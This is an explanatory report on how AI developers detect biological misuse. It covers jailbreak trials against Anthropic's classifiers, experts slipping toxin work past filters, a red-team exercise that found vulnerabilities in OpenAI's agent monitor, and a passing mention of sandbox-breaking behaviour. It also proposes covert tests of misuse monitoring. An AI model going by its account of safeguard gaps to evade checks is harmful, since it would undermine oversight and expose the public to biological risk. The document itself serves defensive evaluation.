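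The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. That looks suspicious, though scientists also have innocent reasons for being vague, such as protecting unpublished results.

The classifier let most of the toxin work through, and Anthropic says this was by design. It built the classifier to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These two users were experts working on new compounds, many of which could have become medicines.

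*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, gives too favourable an impression. Anthropic eventually banned accounts in all five cases, but in three of them Claude had already helped with most or all of the biological work, and in a fourth, weaker Claude models had helped for weeks.

### The role of regional restrictions

All five cases involved people who had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic would notice a trained researcher in a supported country with an ordinary account and a plausible purpose.

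In a broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

The search is more informative than five chosen cases because it covered a defined group over a defined period. It also shows how hard the sorting is, since most of what Anthropic found was ordinary science, even at institutions it already had reason to worry about. But a search that starts from institutions will not find someone who works alone, and it can only cover conversations Anthropic has kept.

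### What the classifier trials measured

Most of the published measurements come from trials in which testers try to jailbreak a model. Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers this way and published the results in early 2025. According to NeuronFeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for success, but nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten.

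Anthropic then built a more practical version, which had a refusal rate on harmless queries 0.38 percentage points higher than an unguarded model's. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The good result against human testers came from the earlier prototype, not this version, although NeuronFeed reports that the updated version was about as robust.

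Further testing uncovered two kinds of attack that could get past these classifiers, so Anthropic built the two-stage version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. None of their attacks got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Result against attacks | Effect on ordinary use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, results published 2025 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Not given | NeuronFeed |
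| Updated version, results published 2025 | Similar robustness | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computing | NeuronFeed |
| Two-stage version, January 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours | 0.05% of traffic refused, about 1% more computing | *Constitutional Classifiers++* and Anthropic |
| Fable 5 update, August 2026 | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than before | Anthropic |
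| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | As robust as Fable 5.1, according to the company | About 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Help Net Security |

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is about one exchange in 2,000. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than that, even if every refusal was a mistake. That would be far too high for deciding whom to report to the police, but it is tolerable for blocking, where a mistake usually deprives an innocent user of one answer.

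The trials provide less evidence about the catch rate. An attack counted as successful only if it worked on all eight target questions, so one that got detailed answers to seven would have counted as a failure. This standard is reasonable for measuring sustained help, because someone planning a biological attack would probably need answers to many questions. But it could miss an attack on the safeguards that gave a trained person the one answer they lacked.

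The trials also tested only whether people could force answers to questions that Anthropic had already decided to forbid. In the third, fourth and fifth cases, the scientists needed no jailbreak because the classifier allowed their questions. A classifier that resisted every jailbreak could therefore still let the toxin work through.

### Fewer blocks and the question of safety

The figures for Fable measure changes in how often it blocks biology requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 40 per cent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as Fable 5 did after the August update, the two reductions together mean that Fable 5.2 would block about nine requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

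Anthropic could have achieved this by training the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, which need not make the model less safe. Or it could have raised the classifier's threshold for blocking requests, which would let more dangerous ones through. Anthropic says the August classifier is better at telling harmless biology from dual-use biology, so at least some of the improvement came from more accurate classification.

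The August announcement does not give the share of harmful test requests that each version missed, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much the versions' safeguards differ. The UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release, but the claim that its safeguards are as robust as the previous version's comes from Anthropic.

Some outside evidence suggests that the safeguards do block risky biology requests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes benchmarks of abilities relevant to biological risk, such as solving problems in laboratory work. Some newer models score lower on them than older models in the same family because their safeguards block risky tasks. But scores have continued to rise across the field, even with refusals counted against them, as models have become better at the tasks they still perform.

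### Checking the user as well as the message

Better classifiers cannot fully solve the dual-use problem. When legitimate and malicious researchers are equally likely to send a message, the developer cannot use its content to tell which of them sent it. The developer needs other information, such as who the user is and where they work.

Suppose that 100,000 legitimate toxicologists and ten malicious ones all want to ask the same questions (the numbers are invented). A classifier that screens only the questions has to block everyone or let everyone through. Suppose the developer instead vets users, and admits 80 per cent of the legitimate toxicologists and 20 per cent of the malicious ones. Then 80,000 legitimate toxicologists get the model's help, and eight of the ten malicious ones do not.

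Anthropic drew the same conclusion from the toxin cases, arguing that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that, by default, vetted users of Mythos must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This monitoring is an important part of the scheme because a single check cannot show what a user will do later.

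The retention requirement may put off companies with valuable research to protect. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems. This would make monitoring compatible with zero data retention.

Trusted access also has weaknesses. Checking an applicant's employer and field does not establish their intentions, so a malicious scientist with a good job could pass. The bird flu researcher had a credible institutional background and might have been a convincing applicant if applying from a supported country. Admitted users could also lend or sell their access, or have their credentials stolen. These risks are easier to manage with trusted access than with anonymous accounts, because the developer knows which organisation to hold responsible.

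The programmes also let AI companies decide who may do which research with the most capable models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A small laboratory that fails a company's checks could fall behind its competitors even if it has done nothing wrong.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind plans to give it trusted access to its Gemini models. The lab could eventually help set the rules for access, though that is not yet one of its stated jobs.

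### Why novices are easier to stop

The evidence supports more confidence in safeguards against novices than against trained researchers. Novices are more likely to need the basic information about known weapons that Anthropic built its classifiers to withhold. They are also more likely to reveal their intentions and less able to recognise a wrong answer. Experienced testers spent thousands of hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so beginners would probably struggle too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices showed no clear benefit on the main measure even with the classifiers switched off, though it used models from 2025.

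Trained researchers can give good reasons for their questions and make better use of the answers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.

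The same trial showed that the model had serious limits. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. The blogger agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have led it to decide otherwise.

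These figures measure time saved, and the participants' opinions are weak evidence of what they could have done unaided. Still, a model that can save an expert many days of work warrants careful safeguards. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is also a reason to pay attention to the Opus class. Opus 5, an earlier model in that class, wrote the application in the third case and receives the biology requests that Fable blocks.

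Trained researchers also have more alternatives. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) is an interview with Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. Her team found that several open-weight models had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Researchers can also use specialised biological design tools, which a chatbot's classifier cannot block.

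Guerra stresses that information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. Her team recommends stronger model safeguards and managed access, as well as screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, monitoring for early signs of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who was responsible. Gene-synthesis screening does not depend on which AI model someone used, so it could stop a researcher whose questions had seemed legitimate and passed every classifier.

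## How the capacity to stop a catastrophic attempt could be measured

Nobody can count the real attempts at mass harm, and they are too rare to wait for. Testers can instead stage attempts and count how many the developer stops. Testers have done this several times at American airports, and the results show how little the number of catches can reveal about a defence.

### Guns at airport checkpoints

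The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, publishes a count of intercepted firearms that is much like the developers' counts of disrupted operations. It intercepted 6,678 firearms in 2024, about 94 per cent of them loaded, and 6,737 in 2023 (TSA, 2025). *For the First Time Since 2020, Guns Seized at TSA Checkpoints Drop* (Neavling) gives the 2024 rate as 7.4 guns per million passengers, down from 7.8.

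Neither figure is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many guns passengers carried. Passengers brought about 7,000 guns to checkpoints in 2024 if screeners found 95 per cent of them, and about 33,000 if screeners found 20 per cent. The agency runs a campaign on how to pack and declare a gun, which suggests that many of the people it catches made a mistake. Catching them is weak evidence that screeners would find a weapon someone had hidden.

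Undercover tests provide better evidence. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, sends staff through checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Since they caught only three of the 70 attempts, the true catch rate for such attempts was probably between 1 and 12 per cent.

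The figure of 67 came from officials briefed on the results, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials confirmed it. It is not an official published figure. The unclassified summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), withholds both the number of tests and the results. But Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified to Congress as inspector general that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested. (The news stories had said "dozens" of airports.)

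In one test, an undercover agent set off a metal detector, but the screener who then searched him by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The alarm would have counted as a success in a test of the detector alone. Roth's staff tested the whole checkpoint and found failures in the equipment, the procedures and the screeners' work.

The department did not dispute the results. Its secretary, Jeh Johnson, ordered changes, and officials told ABC News that airports had other layers of security, such as bomb-sniffing dogs. Roth thought the tests did reflect the effectiveness of aviation security as a whole, and that it would be misleading to suggest otherwise. The results should not have surprised the TSA, since its own internal tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

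Later results were better but still poor. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent, citing one unnamed source. The official summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017), confirms only that the tests found vulnerabilities. The TSA accepted the findings. Five years later, the inspector general tested checked-baggage screening and again found weaknesses, as the title of *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) indicates.

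Roth's testimony also contains a warning that a few impressive catches do not show that a large programme based on the same idea will work. American officials had twice stopped terrorists because of their suspicious behaviour. In 1999 a customs officer had a nervous driver's car searched and found explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned away a man whom investigators later identified as the intended 20th hijacker of September 11. The TSA spent about $878 million between 2007 and 2012 on a programme to spot suspicious behaviour at airports. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then analysed more than 400 studies and concluded that the behavioural signs might not be effective in identifying dangerous people.

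### A covert test on a live AI service

A developer could commission undercover tests of its defences. Outsiders already test AI models, but usually at the developer's invitation and with its cooperation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. A covert test would also examine how well staff review flagged accounts and decide whom to ban.

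First, a few senior people at the developer agree with an outside body on what the testers may do and on the point at which a tester has received enough help for the attempt to count as a success. The developer must catch the tester before this point, which stands in for the harm because a staged attempt causes none.

The testers then open ordinary accounts on the live service. Each tester plays a character with an invented background and a harmful aim. Half of the characters are careless and half are careful.

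Nobody tells the monitoring staff about the test, because they would then look harder than usual. Keeping such a secret is difficult even for a government. *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2009) examines the TSA's part in exposing the methods of the inspector general's undercover tests.

The testers work for weeks or months, because many real operations last that long. If the developer bans a character, the tester tries to return under another name. When the test ends, the organisers go through the developer's records and score every attempt. The table shows what the results might look like for 80 characters (the numbers are invented).

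| Result | Careless characters | Careful characters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged by an automated filter | 38 | 14 |
| Banned after human review | 36 | 8 |
| Banned before the finish line | 30 | 4 |
| Median time from first worrying request to ban | 2 days | 19 days |
| Banned again after returning | 27 of 36 | 2 of 8 |

In the table, the catch rate is 75 per cent for careless characters and 10 per cent for careful ones. The filter missed 26 of the careful characters, reviewers cleared six of the 14 it flagged, and four of the eight bans came too late. The developer would learn that it most needed a better filter, but that a better filter alone would not be enough.

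Forty attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The true catch rate for careful characters could plausibly be from 3 to 24 per cent, though even 24 per cent would be poor. Proving that a defence is good takes many more tests. Even if the developer had stopped all 40 attempts, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, by the rule of three. But testers can stage hundreds of attempts in a year instead of waiting for real ones.

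### Keeping the test safe

The testers should never obtain instructions for a weapon. The organisers can choose questions that look alarming together but have harmless or widely published answers, and end each attempt when the tester reaches the finish line. A few vetted specialists should write the questions and store the transcripts securely.

A successful test could also bring armed police to a tester's door, so someone who knows about the exercise has to check every referral before it leaves the company, hold back any about testers and score those as sent. The same person should stop warnings about invented characters from reaching other developers or governments. Testers also need written permission, in case a bank or the police notice them first.

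The worst possible side effect is that a reviewer mistakes a real planner for a tester, so staff must treat every suspicious account as real until the organisers tell them otherwise. The developer should also leave test accounts out of its published totals, or it could increase its number of disruptions by testing itself more often.

The results could help attackers by revealing weak points, and Roth accepted that the TSA was right to classify his detailed findings. But secrecy can also prevent repairs. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding from its latest undercover tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told Congress that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026, four months after the final report, the inspector general wrote that he had received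 no evidence that it had.

An AI developer could give the full results immediately to the staff who have to fix the problems and to a government body. After the repairs and a retest, it could publish the catch rates but keep the methods secret. A low published rate might still encourage someone to try, but if the developer published nothing, outsiders would have to rely on leaks, as they did with the TSA.

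### How the testers' skill affects the result

John Pistole, who ran the TSA in 2013, called its own undercover testers "super terrorists". He told Congress that they knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that even the best terrorists could not. If so, a failed test is weak evidence of how the checkpoint would do against an ordinary attacker. The TSA could not use this excuse in 2015, because Roth's testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", which makes their success much more worrying.

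The results of testing an AI developer would also depend on who the testers were. A former member of its safety team would know what triggers an alert, so the developer would probably catch him less often than most real misusers. An office worker reading from a script would be easier to catch than a determined attacker. The most useful testers would be trained scientists with no inside knowledge, because they resemble the people current safeguards handle worst. A developer should publish a separate result for each group, with a description of the testers.

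Skill also matters when testers attack a model's filters openly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's testers spent thousands of hours on the company's biological classifiers without finding one. The two systems are too different for a fair comparison, but readers can learn little from the number of hours unless they know how skilled the testers were.

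The choice of scenarios affects the result too. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA officials had chosen scenarios for covert tests largely by professional judgement, and recommended that they base the choice more on risk. The choice is difficult partly because tests have two purposes, which GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) describes as finding vulnerabilities and measuring performance. Testers looking for vulnerabilities should try whatever seems most likely to succeed, but a fair measure of performance needs a mix of attempts like those the developer can expect to face.

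Nobody knows the right mixture of catastrophic misuse attempts to test, so a catch rate from covert tests would apply only to the kinds of attempt the testers had thought of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said of evaluations in general that it is "very difficult" to make their results informative outside the settings tested.

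### Evidence from the developers' own records

Developers could publish more useful numbers without staging any attempts. The simplest would be how many accounts they screened, how many their filters flagged, how many a person reviewed and how many they banned. Readers could then see whether a rise in bans came from more users, more flags or stricter reviewers. These totals would reveal nothing about individual users and little that would help an attacker, though companies may want to keep the size of their business secret.

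The numbers also have to cover the same categories each year. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the TSA stopped collecting figures for most prohibited items in August 2008 and has published only the number of firearms since 2010. An AI developer that reported only its easiest category would give readers a similarly narrow view.

Denominators of this kind still leave out misuse that the filters didn't flag. To estimate it, a developer could have people read a random sample of unflagged accounts. If one account in 1,000 were running a scam the filters had missed, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100. But if only ten accounts in a billion belonged to people planning mass murder, the same sample would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Sampling works for common misuse but is almost useless for the rarest kind, and it intrudes on users' privacy as much as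 reviewing false alarms does.

Developers can learn more about rare misuse by reviewing cases they failed to detect but that came to light through, for example, an arrest, a lawsuit or a tip. Roth's testimony includes three counterterrorism failures with different causes. Seventeen of the 19 hijackers of September 11 were unknown to American intelligence. Some officials knew about the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but he was not on the watch lists. The FBI had looked into one of the Boston Marathon bombers about two years before the attack and decided that he was not a terrorist threat. Preventing these failures would have required wider detection in the first case, better sharing of information in the second and better judgement in the third.

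Reviewers could sort cases of AI misuse in the same way. The Tumbler Ridge case would count as a failure both to refer a user and to spot her return. Sorting 30 such cases would show a developer which failure was most common, but not what share of misuse attempts it catches.

Developers can carry out these reviews only if they have kept the old conversations. A company that is being sued also has good reason not to write a frank account of its mistakes. A law could stop claimants from using the reviews in court, but then victims would find it harder to prove negligence. Publishing every detail would show attackers what had worked, so a public version might give only the stage at which each case went wrong.

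Developers could find more misses by comparing their lists of banned users. For example, if OpenAI bans an operation that has also been using Claude unnoticed, the comparison would reveal that Anthropic missed it. The ban dates would show how much longer Anthropic took to catch the operation, provided that both companies recorded who had tipped off whom. Capture-recapture estimates, which use the overlap between lists to estimate the total number of operations, would be unreliable.

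Users would again lose some privacy. A neutral body could limit this loss by comparing scrambled versions of email addresses and payment details, and telling each company only about the matches. The comparison would still miss anyone careful enough to use different details with each company.

### Outside audit

All of these figures would come from companies with an interest in looking good. An outside auditor could check the totals against the underlying records, read a sample of closed cases and supervise a covert test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of the leading developers' safety and security practices.

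An audit's value depends largely on how much access the auditors have. Roth told Congress that his office could run its tests only because his auditors had unrestricted access to information, and that letting the audited body decide what to disclose is an inherent conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute had less access when it tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

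Wider access lets more people leak trade secrets or read private conversations. An auditor may also have reasons to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, which seems a sensible minimum.

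### What laws and promises cover

Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

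Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, which are developers' own published accounts of how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework promises to monitor accounts for biological misuse, the auditor could check that the monitoring takes place. But the law does not appear to require anyone to measure how many misusers the monitoring would catch.

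California and New York do not require independent audits. All three states' laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, according to DLA Piper (2026), which could eventually produce a list of attempts that developers failed to stop. However, California's definition mainly covers harm that has already occurred, so a developer that stopped an attempt early would probably not have to report it. Latham & Watkins also note that all three laws exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form. A developer might rely on this exclusion if an attacker had used a chatbot to find information that a search engine would also have found.

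The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release and to report serious incidents. This comes closer to misuse detection than the American laws do, because such monitoring can include watching for misuse. But the code does not set a catch rate or require covert tests.

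The developers themselves have promised more access, though none of these promises is legally binding. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

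Anthropic has since given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. But METR cannot see customer data, so it could not check whether Anthropic's investigators had overlooked a dangerous user. A covert test would partly solve this problem, because evaluators could read the testers' conversations without intruding on any customer's privacy.

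SecureBio's work is closer to catastrophic misuse. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments cover how OpenAI's models behave, and the safeguards on them, during training and internal use. None covers the detection of misuse by customers. The blogger also argues that the assessors have much less access than Altman promised, since the projects are short and restrict whom they can talk to.

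A recent exercise shows that testing misuse monitoring would be feasible. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The same approach could be used to test how developers monitor customers, without telling the monitoring staff about the test.

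### Figures a future report could carry

A misuse-disruption report could include these figures each year, separated into nuisance-level, serious and catastrophic misuse:

- accounts screened, flagged, reviewed and banned, and bans reversed on appeal
- covert test attempts, and the share stopped before the finish line, for each level of tester skill
- the median and longest times from the first worrying request to a ban
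- banned users known to have returned, and how long it took to find them again
- known misses, with the stage at which each one got through and whether an outsider reported it
- referrals to police, and how many led to an arrest, a charge or a finding that there was no threat
- the share of use that investigators cannot review afterwards, for example because of zero data retention
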